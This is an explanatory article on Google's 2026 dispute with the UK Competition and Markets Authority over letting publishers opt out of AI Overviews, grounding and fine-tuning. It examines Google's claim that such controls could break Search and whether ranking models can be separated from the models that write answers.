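# Google's January 2026 claim that new publisher controls over AI could break Search

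## How Google Search uses web pages, and the rule the UK proposed

Google Search finds web pages, stores a record of them and answers queries with a ranked list of links. Since 2024 it has also generated its own answers. AI Overviews, which appear above the links, are summaries written by a language model, and AI Mode is a conversational version of Search. Both draw on the same pages as the ordinary results. At the start of 2026, a website could not opt out of the AI answers while keeping its normal listing among the links.

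On 28 January 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, proposed making Google offer publishers an AI opt-out. Google replied the same day that it was exploring such an opt-out, but that new controls must not break Search. Whether they would break it depends on how Search uses web pages and what the CMA proposed.

### One page's path through Search

When a gardening site publishes an article about clearing weeds from a lawn, Googlebot, Google's main crawler (a program that fetches web pages), first has to find it. Usually it follows a link from a page it has already visited, though the site's owner can also submit a list of pages. Googlebot then downloads the text, images and video, and Google runs the page's code in a recent version of its Chrome browser to get roughly what a visitor would see. Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl any given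 page, according to its guide to how Search works. The owner can also tell crawlers which parts of the site not to visit, using a file named robots.txt at the site's root.

Google next processes the gardening article for its index, the searchable record of the pages it has crawled. It analyses the article's words, title and images, groups the article with near-duplicates elsewhere on the web, and picks one page from each group as the version to show. When somebody types a query, Google finds matching pages in the index and puts them in order, a process called ranking. Google says ranking depends on hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. If the article ranks well enough, it appears as a link with a snippet beneath it, a short text from the page that helps the reader decide whether to click.

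For most of Search's history, the process ended there. Sites let Google copy their pages, and Google sent them readers in return.

For some queries, Google now also generates an AI Overview. *AI features and your website*, Google's guidance for site owners, says that an overview appears only when Google's systems judge that it would add something to the ordinary results, and that often they judge it would not. To produce one, the model may run several searches besides the one the user typed, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In an example from later Google guidance, a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds might also trigger searches for the best herbicides, for removing weeds without chemicals and for preventing weeds. Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from the index for these searches. The AI system then goes through the relevant passages and writes an answer, with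 links to pages that support it. Giving a language model pages retrieved at the time of a query, so that its answer draws on them, is called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation.

Google can use the gardening article in an AI Overview without collecting it separately. AI Overviews rely on the same crawler and index as the list of links, and the ranking systems that place the article in that list also select it for the model. A page therefore qualifies as a supporting link in Google's AI features if it is in the index and eligible to appear in Search with a snippet, with no further technical requirement.

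AI Overviews have changed the trade. An overview may answer the question well enough that the reader never visits the gardening site, even though the site supplied part of the answer.

### Training, fine-tuning and grounding

Besides grounding, AI systems can also use web pages for training and fine-tuning. Training uses very large amounts of data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Google trains a family of general-purpose models called Gemini and derives the models behind AI Overviews from it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task, such as writing summaries that stay close to the search results it is given.

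These uses differ in how easily Google can stop them. Grounding happens separately for each query, so once Google stops passing the gardening article to the model, the next answer won't use it. Training has lasting effects on the model's parameters. Google told the regulator that it could not feasibly remove pages from models already trained on them, according to the CMA's final decision on the rule, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). An opt-out from training therefore applies to future models and future rounds of fine-tuning, while an opt-out from grounding can change what a searcher reads within days. Much of the argument between Google and its critics is about which of these uses an opt-out should cover.

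### The controls that sites had in January 2026

The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), which set out the proposed rule, identifies three main ways a site could keep its pages out of Google's generative AI.

| Control | Where the site puts it | What it blocks | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| noindex | In the page's code or the header sent with it | The page's appearance anywhere in Search, AI features included | Nothing in Search |
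| nosnippet | In the page's code or the header sent with it | The text preview under the link, and direct use of the page in AI Overviews and AI Mode | A link in the ordinary results, without its description |
| Google-Extended | In robots.txt | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding outside Search | Everything in Search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode |

Noindex and nosnippet work page by page, and Googlebot has to fetch a page to read either of them. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* warns that a site that blocks Googlebot in robots.txt also hides its own noindex instruction. Changes take effect only after Google crawls the page again, which Google says can take from several days to several months.

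One of the milder versions of nosnippet, max-snippet, caps the number of characters Google may show in the ordinary snippet. It also limits how much of the page can go directly into an AI answer, so a site can't use it to reduce one without reducing the other.

Google lists Google-Extended among its crawlers, but it doesn't fetch pages. Google describes it as a robots.txt token that controls what Google may do with pages its existing crawlers collect. It applies to the Gemini apps and to Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses that build on its models. Google states that using the token doesn't affect a site's ranking in Search. It doesn't affect AI Overviews either. A publisher can use it to keep its pages out of the training of the parent Gemini models, but Google can still ground an AI Overview in those pages and, to the extent that it fine-tunes models within Search, use them for that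 too.

None of the three controls removes a page from AI Overviews while leaving its ordinary listing intact. In its August 2025 guidance, Google explains that it governs both through the same settings because "AI is built into Search and integral to how Search functions".

The CMA found these controls insufficient. Noindex removes a publisher from Search entirely, and in the CMA's view publishers have no realistic option but to let Google crawl them for Search. (The CMA uses "publisher" to mean anyone who makes content available on the web, which includes the gardening site as well as a national newspaper.) Nosnippet keeps a page out of AI answers and leaves its link in Search, but the CMA objected that fewer people click on a link without a description under it. It also thought that the site's ranking would probably suffer.

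The regulator had a figure from Google for the loss of clicks. In February 2019, EU legislators were settling the text of a copyright directive, and Google opposed an article that would have restricted the use of even very short extracts from news articles without a contract. Google's *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive*, a blog post from that month, described an experiment in the EU that reduced how much of news pages Search showed. The strictest version showed only web addresses and fragments of headlines, with no preview images. A "moderate" version, which showed the publication title, the address and video thumbnails, reduced traffic to news publishers by 45 per cent. Many users went instead to non-news sites, social media and video sites, and the number of Google searches rose as people looked for other ways to find the information.

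The figure is limited as evidence about 2026 because, as the CMA noted, it predates generative features in Search. It therefore does not measure how much a missing snippet matters on a results page that opens with an AI Overview. Google published it to persuade legislators and gave no sample size or duration. The display Google tested was only broadly similar to nosnippet. For example, it kept video thumbnails, whereas nosnippet removes video previews and may leave a still image. The experiment also seems to have trimmed results for news publishers as a group. A single site that adopts nosnippet could lose more, because its rivals would keep their snippets. But Google cannot easily dispute the direction of the effect, since it argued in 2019 that snippets bring publishers readers. The CMA also cited internal Google data on this point but withheld the contents from the published version.

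Several publishers complained to the CMA that Google-Extended was vague. Google had defined the control by naming particular products, and the publishers said they could not tell which services fell outside it or what would happen when Google launched new ones.

Publishers also lacked the information to judge whether any of these choices would help or hurt them. Google did not tell them how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews. Search Console, its reporting tool for site owners, combined clicks from AI features with all other clicks from Search. Publishers who collected results pages automatically to find out would have breached Google's terms of service.

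### Why the CMA could set a rule for Google

*Google's general search services* (2026), the introduction to the CMA's January proposals, explains that the CMA's power to tell a company how to design its search engine's settings comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Regulators do not ordinarily have this power. Under the Act, the CMA can investigate a technology firm and designate it as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity. The firm must have turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, and a position of strategic significance. Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing and imposes no rules by itself.

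The CMA opened its first such investigation, into Google's search services, in January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October 2025. Google handles more than 90 per cent of general search queries in the UK, and its share among traditional search engines has stayed above that level for at least 15 years. The CMA concluded that Google's strength would probably last at least another five years. It saw AI assistants as an emerging threat, but one too uncertain to change that conclusion. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of Search, but not the Gemini assistant or Vertex AI.

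How much this matters to a publisher depends on how many of its readers come from Google. The CMA analysed data from 13 news and press publishers and found that Google Search supplied 37 per cent of their online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. The figure includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles. It covers only the press, and other sites that the CMA counts as publishers, such as shops or gardening sites, may depend on Google more or less.

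Once the CMA has designated a firm, it can impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules on how the firm must behave in the designated activity. Each requirement must serve at least one of the Act's three aims (fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency) and belong to a type that the Act lists. For the core of the publisher rule, the CMA relied on the type that stops a firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its services alongside another. The CMA treated the link between ordinary results and AI answers as a kind of bundling, because a publisher that wanted to appear in ordinary results also had to supply content for AI answers.

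The CMA must consult the public before it imposes a requirement, consider the likely benefits to consumers, and show that the rule is proportionate. To be proportionate, the rule must be effective, go no further than its aim requires, be the least onerous of any equally effective options, and cause no disadvantages out of proportion to that aim. If Google were right that new controls could break Search, the CMA would therefore have a legal reason to narrow the rule or drop it.

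### What the CMA proposed for publishers

The draft publisher requirement of 28 January would have required Google to give publishers effective controls over AI uses of their pages. Publishers could have withheld pages from both training and grounding in products outside Search, such as the Gemini assistant. Within Search, they could have withheld pages from grounding, and so from AI Overviews and AI Mode. The draft left out fine-tuning within Search, after Google had objected that the models involved also help rank pages.

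For the first set, the CMA expected Google to keep Google-Extended and clarify its scope. For the second, Google would have to build a new control, which the CMA wanted to work for both directories and single pages. A directory is a section of a website, and the top-level directory is the whole site, so a publisher could remove everything in one step or only a section, such as its paywalled articles. With page-level control, a newspaper could leave most of its articles in AI Overviews but remove an investigation that a garbled summary might damage, or a page that readers would have no reason to click after reading the summary.

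The CMA set out these two levels in its interpretative notes, which explain how it reads a rule, rather than in the draft rule. Google could have taken a different approach from the one in the notes if it showed that its approach complied with the rule.

An opt-out that made a site lose its place in the results would have had the same drawback as nosnippet, so the draft banned retaliation. Google could not keep or introduce ranking signals intended to push down pages that had opted out, and it could not display those pages differently in the ordinary results, so they would keep their snippets. The ban on downranking depends on Google's purpose, and the CMA conceded that Google might be unable to control every second-order effect of the controls on its ranking algorithm. If a publisher opted out and its pages then fell in the results, the fall would not by itself prove a breach.

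Google also could not get around a refusal by other means, such as paying a third party to crawl the site, but the CMA did allow it to use open-source datasets that had obtained the same content legally. The CMA wanted Google to define the scope of the controls by function, covering any service that answers users' queries with a substantial amount of generated text based on publishers' content, so that they would apply to new features regardless of name.

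On transparency, the draft required Google to explain how it uses pages for training and grounding, and to report how each publisher's content performs in the AI features of Search. The measures the CMA listed were how often a publisher's content appears in those features, how often people click through from it, and the ratio of the two, all separate from the figures for ordinary results. The attribution duty was softer, in that Google would have to take reasonable steps to credit its sources accurately and, where a page contributed significantly to an answer, to give the reader a clear way to reach it. The CMA accepted that generated answers cannot always be completely accurate, and asked Google to publish what it does to measure and correct errors.

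The draft did not require Google to pay for content. The CMA described control as an important precondition for publishers to negotiate reasonable terms, but acknowledged that control would not solve all their problems. The CMA considered requiring Google to use separate crawlers for search and for AI, but did not propose it.

The CMA proposed three other requirements on the same day: fair and transparent ranking of search results, screens on Android phones and in Chrome that let people choose their search engine, and easier transfer of people's search data to other services. The consultation on all four closed on 25 February 2026. On 3 June the CMA imposed a stronger version of the publisher requirement. This version extended the controls to training and fine-tuning inside Search and wrote the directory and page levels into the rule.

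## What Google said, and the argument it contains

Google answered the CMA on 28 January 2026 with a five-paragraph blog post, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. It began by calling the subject complex, because it "can affect how people find information and how websites get found in Search". Google listed the controls it already offered and announced that it was "exploring updates" that would let sites opt out of Search's generative features specifically. In the next paragraph, it warned that new controls must "avoid breaking Search in a way that leads to a fragmented or confusing experience" and be "simple and scalable" for website owners. Google closed by saying it was optimistic about finding a way forward.

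Google gave the press the same text, without the opening paragraph, as a statement by Ron Eden, its principal for product management. The trade publication Press Gazette printed the statement in *Google 'exploring updates' to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026).

Google said that an opt-out must be designed so that it doesn't break Search, by which it meant making the experience fragmented or confusing for users. It did not say that an opt-out would do this, and it gave no technical explanation or example of a control that would. Some coverage was blunter. Business Insider's report, excerpted in Briefly's *Google warns against 'breaking Search,' as pressure mounts over web future*, opened by saying that Search could break if regulators forced strict new controls on Google.

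The same report called the offer to explore an opt-out a major concession, and it was a change of position. In its first submission in the case, in February 2025, Google (2025) told the CMA that 44 per cent of news publishers reportedly already used its controls over AI training, and that the regulator should review the evidence closely before deciding that those controls fell short. The training controls did not let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews.

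The publishers and campaigners Tobitt quoted that week responded more to the CMA's proposal than to Google's warning, and they wanted the proposal to go further. Owen Meredith, chief executive of the News Media Association, which represents UK newspapers, welcomed the opt-out but asked the CMA to consider fully separating Google's crawlers and requiring Google to negotiate payment. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a non-profit that had complained to the CMA about AI Overviews in 2025, insisted that Google must not demote sites that opted out. Tim Cowen of the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, thought an opt-out would only deprive publishers of the "meagre crumbs of traffic" that AI Overviews still sent them. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quoted Barry Schwartz, founder of the news site Search Engine Roundtable, as saying that Google had already thought of ways to offer an opt-out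 and had chosen the least helpful one.

### Where Google said that AI is part of Search

Business Insider also attributed to Google the claims that AI has been core to Search for more than a decade and that sharp opt-outs could undermine how people find information and how sites get discovered. Neither claim is in the January post. There, Google used "for years" in reference to the controls it had given publishers, and wrote only that AI is "increasingly" becoming a core part of how people find information. It did not mention separating AI from Search. Business Insider paraphrased both claims, and they are best read as an explanation of Google's wider position.

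Google had made the first point before. In October 2023 it was testing the Search Generative Experience, the forerunner of AI Overviews, and site owners wanted to know why Google-Extended did not apply to it. A spokesperson answered that AI was "built into Search, not bolted on", and that Google had used AI and large language models in Search "for many years", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Robots Directive Does Not Work For Search Generative Experience* (2023). In the February 2025 submission, Google gave the period as "almost a decade", which roughly matches Business Insider's figure.

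In 2023 Google justified having no separate opt-out by arguing that AI was part of Search, so the controls for Search also covered AI, and a site that disliked the AI answers could block Googlebot. Google still gave that reason in its guidance for site owners in 2025. By January 2026 it was offering to explore a separate opt-out, so it could no longer argue that AI's place in Search made one unnecessary.

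Google had already argued privately to the CMA against separating AI from Search. The CMA summarised the argument in a consultation document published on the same day as the blog post. Google had told it that the fine-tuned models behind AI answers also help Search to interpret queries and rank pages. Google therefore argued that a control covering "generative" models but not "ranking" models would rest on a false dichotomy, since a model built for one purpose can later serve others. It said it would probably have to develop and maintain duplicate models to keep the two apart. It also argued that publishers did not need such a control. In its account, fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, while grounding supplies the information that appears in the answer, so only grounding could produce a substitute for a publisher's page.

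### The submission of 25 February and the post of 18 March

Four weeks after the blog post, Google filed its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026). The response covers all four of the CMA's proposals in 58 pages, about 18 of which concern publishers. Google said it had spent the intervening weeks discussing the publisher proposal with publishers and now saw the "potential utility" to them of its core measures, an opt-out from grounding in Search and a clearer definition of Google-Extended. It considered both "achievable".

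Only about two of the 18 pages deal directly with the design of the controls, and Google spent most of that space on measures that the CMA had left out of its draft or had merely asked about:

- **Separate crawlers.** Google called this "an extreme structural remedy". It predicted major disruption to Search and its users, engineers diverted from new features to rebuilding old ones, and potentially twice the crawling load on sites that wanted to appear in AI products. It saw no advantage over the opt-out that the CMA had proposed.
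- **An opt-out from training and fine-tuning within Search.** Google repeated that the models involved contribute to ranking and added a consequence for publishers. If a site withheld its pages from a model that helps to rank them, Search might judge their relevance less accurately, and the site could drop in the results.
- **Splitting Google-Extended into one control for training and another for grounding.** The CMA had invited evidence on this. Google objected that it would have to rewire its infrastructure worldwide, and that the split would be a "free-rider's charter": publishers could take the traffic that comes with being cited while refusing the training that makes the products possible.

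The January warning reappears about ten pages later, in a discussion of factual errors. Google argued against withdrawing a single page that an AI answer had garbled, because the answers vary from one occasion to the next and removing one page might not fix a systematic error. It said it would also have to keep re-crawling pages as their owners opted them in and out, which would burden both Google and the sites. It said the result might be "user confusion and a fragmented and inconsistent user experience". This February wording is close to that of the January blog post, but Google was now applying it to page-level opt-outs rather than to any new controls.

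Much of the rest is about transparency and attribution. Google accepted that it should define Google-Extended by function rather than by a list of products. It opposed outside testing of its controls, arguing that publishers can check for themselves by typing in questions about their own content. It also resisted having to credit every page that contributes significantly to an answer. It gave the example of a user asking for the population of London. The model may retrieve pages about London in Canada and then discard them, and Google said a list of credits that included those pages would help nobody.

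Google argued that once publishers could opt out, it would have every incentive to credit them well and show them the benefits of being included, so the CMA did not need to regulate attribution too. This argument depends on the opt-out working and on enough publishers using it for Google to notice.

In this part of the submission, Google also called Search "an integrated product and not merely a collection of separable features". It was arguing that it should not have to report a publisher's clicks separately for AI Overviews and AI Mode, not discussing opt-outs, although this is the phrase that sounds most like the case against separation. Google ended the publisher section by attacking the CMA's evidence, including its 37 per cent figure for news publishers' referrals, which Google called incorrect.

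On 18 March Google (2026) summarised its position in another blog post. It was now "developing" the opt-out it had been "exploring" in January. The paragraph on publishers contains no warning about Search. Google's complaints were about other matters, mainly the extra screens asking Android users to choose a search engine and third-party ideas that it thought would expose its ranking systems to manipulation. In June, Google announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it was beginning to test the control.

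### The argument in premises

Google did not set out its case step by step in any of these documents. Put together, they give an argument like this:

1. AI is woven into Search. The systems that write answers share a crawler, an index and some of their models with the systems that rank pages.
2. Separating them would make ranking worse.
3. It would fragment what users see.
4. It would be costly and complex, both for Google to build and for sites to manage.
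5. Any new controls should therefore be limited.

The first premise has a historical version and an engineering version. The historical version is that Google has used AI in Search for about a decade. This gives the argument little support, because AI Overviews reached the UK only in September 2024, so for most of that decade Google used AI to rank pages without using it to write answers above them. To get from the first premise to the second, Google needs the engineering version, which is that the same models both rank pages and write answers. Google made that claim to the CMA but left it out of the January post.

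The premises about users and cost don't depend on the first, so showing that ranking and answering can be fully separated would rebut only part of Google's argument. Even if the two ran on entirely separate models, AI answers might become patchy when some sites withdrew, and a new control might still be expensive.

Google also changed what it meant by "limited". In February 2025 it suggested that the existing controls might be enough. A year later it accepted a new opt-out from grounding, but opposed a page-level version, control over fine-tuning inside Search, splitting Google-Extended, and separate crawlers. Because the rule had to be proportionate, Google had reason to argue that each alternative would both do harm and give publishers nothing extra.

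### What "separation" and "break" can mean

People on both sides speak of separating AI from Search, but they can mean at least three different things. A publisher might withhold its pages from AI answers, by opting out of grounding. It might withhold them from training and fine-tuning. Or Google might have to collect pages for the two purposes with different crawlers. "Break" is just as loose. It can mean that some part of Search stops working, that Search works but gives worse results, or that somebody bears a cost or loses business. Google's assertions up to the end of February 2026 fall into these pairings:

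| What would be separated | Search stops working | Search gives worse results | Someone bears a cost or loses business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages from AI answers | Not asserted; Google called the control achievable | Asserted in January as a risk of new controls in general, and in February of page-level opt-outs | Asserted for page-level opt-outs, because of repeated crawling |
| Pages from training and fine-tuning | Called "unworkable" within Search | Asserted: sites that opt out could be ranked less accurately | Asserted: duplicate models, slower innovation, free-riding by publishers |
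| Crawlers | Called "unworkable" | Asserted as "major disruption" to users, without detail | Asserted: re-engineering costs and up to double the crawling load on sites |

The first column has the least support. In February Google called separate crawlers and fine-tuning controls within Search "unworkable", but it did not explain how either would make Search fail. The reasons it gave were about quality and expense. It did not claim that the opt-out at the centre of the dispute would cause a technical failure.

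Google's claims about worse results are more specific. A page-level opt-out would confuse searchers, while a fine-tuning opt-out would mainly hurt the site that chose it, by lowering its position in the results, and would hurt searchers only to the extent that they then missed a good page. Google said only that both might happen, and its published text gave no measurements for either.

Google said little about its own revenue. Parts of the publisher section are blacked out in the published version, but the visible text doesn't claim that opt-outs would reduce Google's advertising income. Google acknowledged there that it would lose material for AI Overviews and AI Mode if publishers withdrew, but it raised this to show that it had good reason to treat them well. The commercial interpretation came from Business Insider, which noted in the report that Briefly excerpted that Search generates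 most of Google's profits.

Of these pairings, Google explained the mechanism most fully for fine-tuning and ranking, which is also the point on which the CMA later changed its mind.

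## Whether the AI that ranks pages can be separated from the AI that writes answers

Google used machine learning to rank pages for years before it began writing answers above them, so its first premise is true as a historical claim. For most of that time, though, the AI interpreted queries and scored pages.

### From RankBrain to Gemini

Google launched RankBrain in 2015. In *How AI powers great search results*, a 2022 post on Google's blog, Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for Search, called it the first deep-learning system in Search. (Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data.) RankBrain learns how words relate to concepts. In Nayak's example, somebody asks for the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain. RankBrain infers from how those words occur together across the web that the consumer is an animal, not a shopper, and that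 the searcher wants the term "apex predator". Google uses RankBrain to help order the top results.

Neural matching followed in 2018. It compares a whole query with a whole page, so Google can find pages that share few words with what the user typed. Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for Search, gave the example of the query "why does my TV look strange", which neural matching could connect to pages about the "soap opera effect", a side effect of a picture setting.

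A year later Google added BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. Google's example was a query about whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needs a visa. Search had been returning pages for Americans visiting Brazil because it gave too little weight to the word "to". BERT turns text into numbers that Search can use to find and order pages, but it does not write prose.

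MUM, which Google announced in 2021, could generate language as well as interpret it, unlike RankBrain, neural matching and BERT. Google used it for narrow tasks, such as recognising the hundreds of names that people around the world searched for Covid vaccines by. Nayak wrote in 2022 that Google was using the three older systems for general ranking, but not MUM.

Google released AI Overviews to the American public in May 2024. It said a Gemini model customised for Search wrote them, working with its existing Search systems. Apart from a trial that began in 2023, this was the first time a model in Google Search routinely wrote the answer itself.

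The US government's antitrust case against Google produced a more detailed account of ranking than Google's blog posts give. Nayak testified at the trial in October 2023 that Google first narrows the index to a manageable set of pages with methods that need less computing power, and that RankBrain then adjusts the scores of only the final 20 or 30, because running it on more would take too much computing power. He also said he thought handing ranking over entirely to deep-learning systems was risky because they are hard to control.

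Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 remedies decision described FastSearch, a system Google uses to supply its Gemini models with web pages. FastSearch uses signals from a ranking model called RankEmbed to return a short ranked list, more quickly than full Search but at lower quality. Gemini then writes from that list, so its answers depend on the ranking. The judge did not describe any dependence in the other direction.

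Google's long use of AI to rank pages shows only that it could not remove AI from Search without harming Search, and nobody had asked it to remove AI. When a query produces no AI Overview, Google still ranks pages without writing an answer from them.

The CMA's proposal also did not apply to the older systems. If the gardening site from the earlier example opted out, Google could still use RankBrain to help rank its article on lawn weeds, and BERT to recognise that a searcher wanted to kill the weeds and not the lawn. The CMA's *Notice Under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026), which contains the binding rule, keeps the same boundary. It defines the relevant features as those in Search that depend on generative AI, together with "the models used to generate responses in them".

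The court record describes Google's systems as they stood between 2023 and 2025, so it is limited as evidence about 2026. Google told the CMA in February 2026 that its generative models were "increasingly integrated" into how Search understands and categorises pages. If so, the earlier separation between the AI that ranks pages and the AI that writes answers may be disappearing.

### If one model does both jobs

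Google's better argument is therefore about engineering. Suppose Google fine-tunes a Gemini model on web pages to make it better at identifying what a page covers and which queries the page answers. Google then uses this same model both to score pages for the list of links and to write AI Overviews.

If the gardening site withholds its pages from fine-tuning, Google has to drop them from the training examples, and the model learns a little less about how such sites write, what they cover and which searches they satisfy. The same model may then underrate the lawn article when scoring it, which would lower the article in the results even though nobody at Google meant to punish the site. Google made this argument in its February response to the CMA.

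Google could avoid the problem by keeping two models, one trained on every page to do the ranking and another trained only on permitted pages to write the answers. Google would have to train, test and run both, and an improvement to one would not automatically carry over to the other. Google's "false dichotomy" objection implies another drawback. A model that only writes answers this year might turn out to be good at ranking next year, but Google would already have trained it on a restricted set of pages.

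This argument is coherent, and unlike the argument from history it gives a mechanism by which an opt-out could make ranking worse, though the effect may be small. A page withheld from fine-tuning stays in the index, so a ranking model can still read the lawn article when scoring it. Search also has to rank pages that no model has trained on, because publishers put up new ones every minute. A ranking model is useful only if what it has learned from old pages carries over to new ones, and the absence of one gardening site is unlikely to make much difference to that.

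The worry gets more serious when many similar sites withdraw together. If most British newspapers withheld their archives, a shared model would have far less British news writing to learn from, with its conventions and local names, and it might assess all such pages less accurately, including those of papers that had stayed in. So the harm Google described probably depends more on how many similar sites withdraw than on any one site's choice.

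Google could measure this by fine-tuning one model with a sample of sites and another without them, then comparing where those sites' pages rank. Neither its published response nor the published parts of the CMA's documents report such a test. Google words its claim tentatively, saying that exclusion "could prevent" an accurate evaluation, which "could inevitably" affect ranking.

The Google-Extended token, which sites have been able to use since September 2023, provides some indirect evidence. If leaving a site out of a model's training damaged the site's ranking, sites that used the token might already have dropped in the results. Google has always said that it doesn't use the token as a ranking signal, but that doesn't rule out an indirect effect. The evidence is also useful only if those sites' pages stayed out of Search's models after the Search division received Gemini, and testimony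 in the American case called that into question.

### The 2025 testimony on training inside Search

In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, testified at the remedies hearing in the antitrust case. According to Bloomberg, Justice Department lawyer Diana Aguilar asked him whether the Search organisation, once it had the Gemini model, could train it on data that publishers had opted out of training, and he agreed that it could, for use in Search.

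Bloomberg also reported that, according to an internal document from August 2024, filtering out material that publishers had opted out cut one body of training text from 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 80 billion. Google was evidently applying the opt-outs at DeepMind's stage.

Aguilar asked Collins what Search was able to do, and the answer does not show how much of the withheld material Search used, if any. The CMA was equally guarded in January, when it said that Google-Extended did not cover fine-tuning within Search, "to the extent that occurs". The two accounts agree on what Google's controls permitted but do not establish what Google did. Headlines nevertheless tended to treat the testimony as an admission that Google was training on everything publishers had refused.

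The testimony helps explain why publishers cared about fine-tuning. Even if a newspaper kept its archive out of Gemini, Search could put it back in at that stage. DeepMind was already filtering out pages from sites that had used Google-Extended, so Google had a record of those pages. In principle, Search could use that record to exclude the same pages from its own fine-tuning, at least for models that only wrote answers.

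### January 2026: the CMA leaves fine-tuning out

Within Search, the draft rule let publishers control only grounding. The CMA said that AI answers in Search follow the retrieved pages closely, so a publisher that could refuse grounding would control the use that affected it most directly.

Google had argued that fine-tuning could not produce a substitute for a publisher's page, because a model that relied only on its training would be static, often out of date and prone to making things up.

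That account is reasonable for news but fits the lawn article less well, because the way to get rid of dandelions does not change from week to week. A model that has learned the method from gardening sites may be able to explain it without retrieving any of them, and a reader who gets a good answer has no more reason to visit the site than if Google had summarised the article.

The CMA set out Google's claims about ranking and duplicate models without saying whether it believed them. A footnote to the claim about duplicate models begins "Google has told us that", and the CMA has blacked out the rest of the sentence.

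### What publishers said in reply

Several publishers called the omission a loophole. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, made the argument most fully in its response, *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services* (2026). It argued that Google could reproduce much of what grounding does by fine-tuning its models often enough on fresh articles, and that a publisher's work would then appear in the answers even if the publisher had refused grounding.

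DMG also thought that fine-tuning could teach a model how journalists write and present a story. It considered this a separate use of its content that Google should pay for. It wanted Google to have to ask permission first, rather than leave publishers to opt out.

The News Media Association also argued that a rule covering only grounding might encourage Google to use more fine-tuning. Google would have to credit the pages it used for grounding, and publishers' refusals would push it towards paying for them, but neither pressure would apply if a model had absorbed the same material through fine-tuning. The association added that Google might one day build a large language model solely for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that under the draft publishers would have had no say over its training.

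Google probably could not entirely replace grounding with continuous fine-tuning, because its answers need current facts and links to sources, and retrieval provides both more cheaply and reliably than repeated retraining. Partial replacement seems more plausible, particularly for reference material and advice. Whether or not Google had such a plan, the draft contained no clear obstacle to it. The draft did bar Google from getting around a refusal by acquiring the same pages from other sources, but in this case Google would already have the pages.

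Publishers also disputed that separation was impractical. The association argued that ranking systems are built to find and order documents, while generative systems produce language, and that Google's architecture treats the two differently. It doubted that Google would need duplicate models, and said the benefit to publishers would justify the expense if Google did. It asked the CMA to test the "false dichotomy" claim instead of assuming it was true.

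The CMA wrote in its January document that Google would probably need duplicate models if it tried to "maintain the hard distinction" between generative and ranking models. Guardian Media Group argued in its *GMG response* (2026) that the word "maintain" implied the systems were already separate, so merging them would be a choice. DMG said it strongly suspected that Google could isolate fine-tuning from ranking if it had no commercial reason to refuse.

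The publishers were guessing about the state of Google's systems in 2026, as the association more or less acknowledged when it complained that publishers had no way of checking what Google said. The Guardian based its inference on one verb in the CMA's paraphrase of a submission that the public hasn't seen. The association's description agrees with the American court record, but it is a general account of how search engines work. In the same passage, the association argued that fine-tuning affects how content is ranked, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the functions are distinct.

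DMG made a different objection, which would hold even if Google's engineering claims were right. The rule was meant to stop Google from using its power over ranking to obtain content for AI. If publishers had to supply material for fine-tuning because they might lose their place in the results by refusing, they would be in the position the rule was meant to end. This is a good reason not to let the design of Google's models settle the matter, but the publisher that opted out would still bear the loss of ranking.

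### Google objects, then says it can be done

In its February response to the same consultation, Google agreed with the CMA's decision to leave fine-tuning out. Besides the argument about ranking, Google said that a fine-tuning control had nothing to do with the complaint that AI answers were taking publishers' traffic, and that the CMA had cited no evidence beyond the worries of several unnamed publishers. In a footnote, it quoted the CMA's legal duty to consult on the requirement "which it proposes to impose", apparently to warn against adding the control later.

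Google's position changed during its talks with the CMA over the following months. According to the CMA's final decision, Google confirmed that it could feasibly respect Google-Extended when fine-tuning Search models "exclusively used in generating responses" in features such as AI Overviews. If a publisher had withheld pages through the token, Google could ensure that this fine-tuning did not add them back. Google also told the CMA that it did not expect to have to build an additional control, given how the CMA had framed the obligation.

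The public knows about these statements only from the CMA's summary, since Google's later submissions are confidential. They are still the best evidence on the question, because Google was describing its own systems and going against its position in February, when it said a fine-tuning control for the features that write answers was unworkable. The statements imply that Google either has models that only write answers or can readily set models aside for that purpose.

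The word "exclusively" limits Google's concession to models that only write answers. Google did not say that it could keep withheld pages out of a model that also ranks pages, which is the case its original argument was about. The concession therefore makes the shared-model argument irrelevant to models that only write answers, without refuting it.

### What the CMA decided in June

The CMA added fine-tuning to the final rule. In its press release of 3 June, it attributed the change to consultation feedback. The CMA gave three reasons in its decision: fine-tuning is an important use of publishers' pages, control over it would strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, and that control would close off the route they had warned about.

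The binding text requires controls over both training and grounding for AI features in Search. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) specify that training includes fine-tuning and that Google should apply a site's choice in Google-Extended to the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode.

The rule is worded more broadly than Google's concession. It covers models used to generate responses and is not limited to models used only for that purpose. On a plain reading, it would cover a model that both ranks pages and writes answers. Google would then have to either keep withheld pages out of that model, whatever the effect on ranking, or split it into one model for ranking and another for writing answers. The published documents do not show whether Google has such a model, or how the CMA would treat one.

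If a site's ranking fell in this way, the site might have no remedy. The CMA's final notes still allow second-order effects on ranking, as the draft did, and a fall caused by a model with less information seems to be such an effect.

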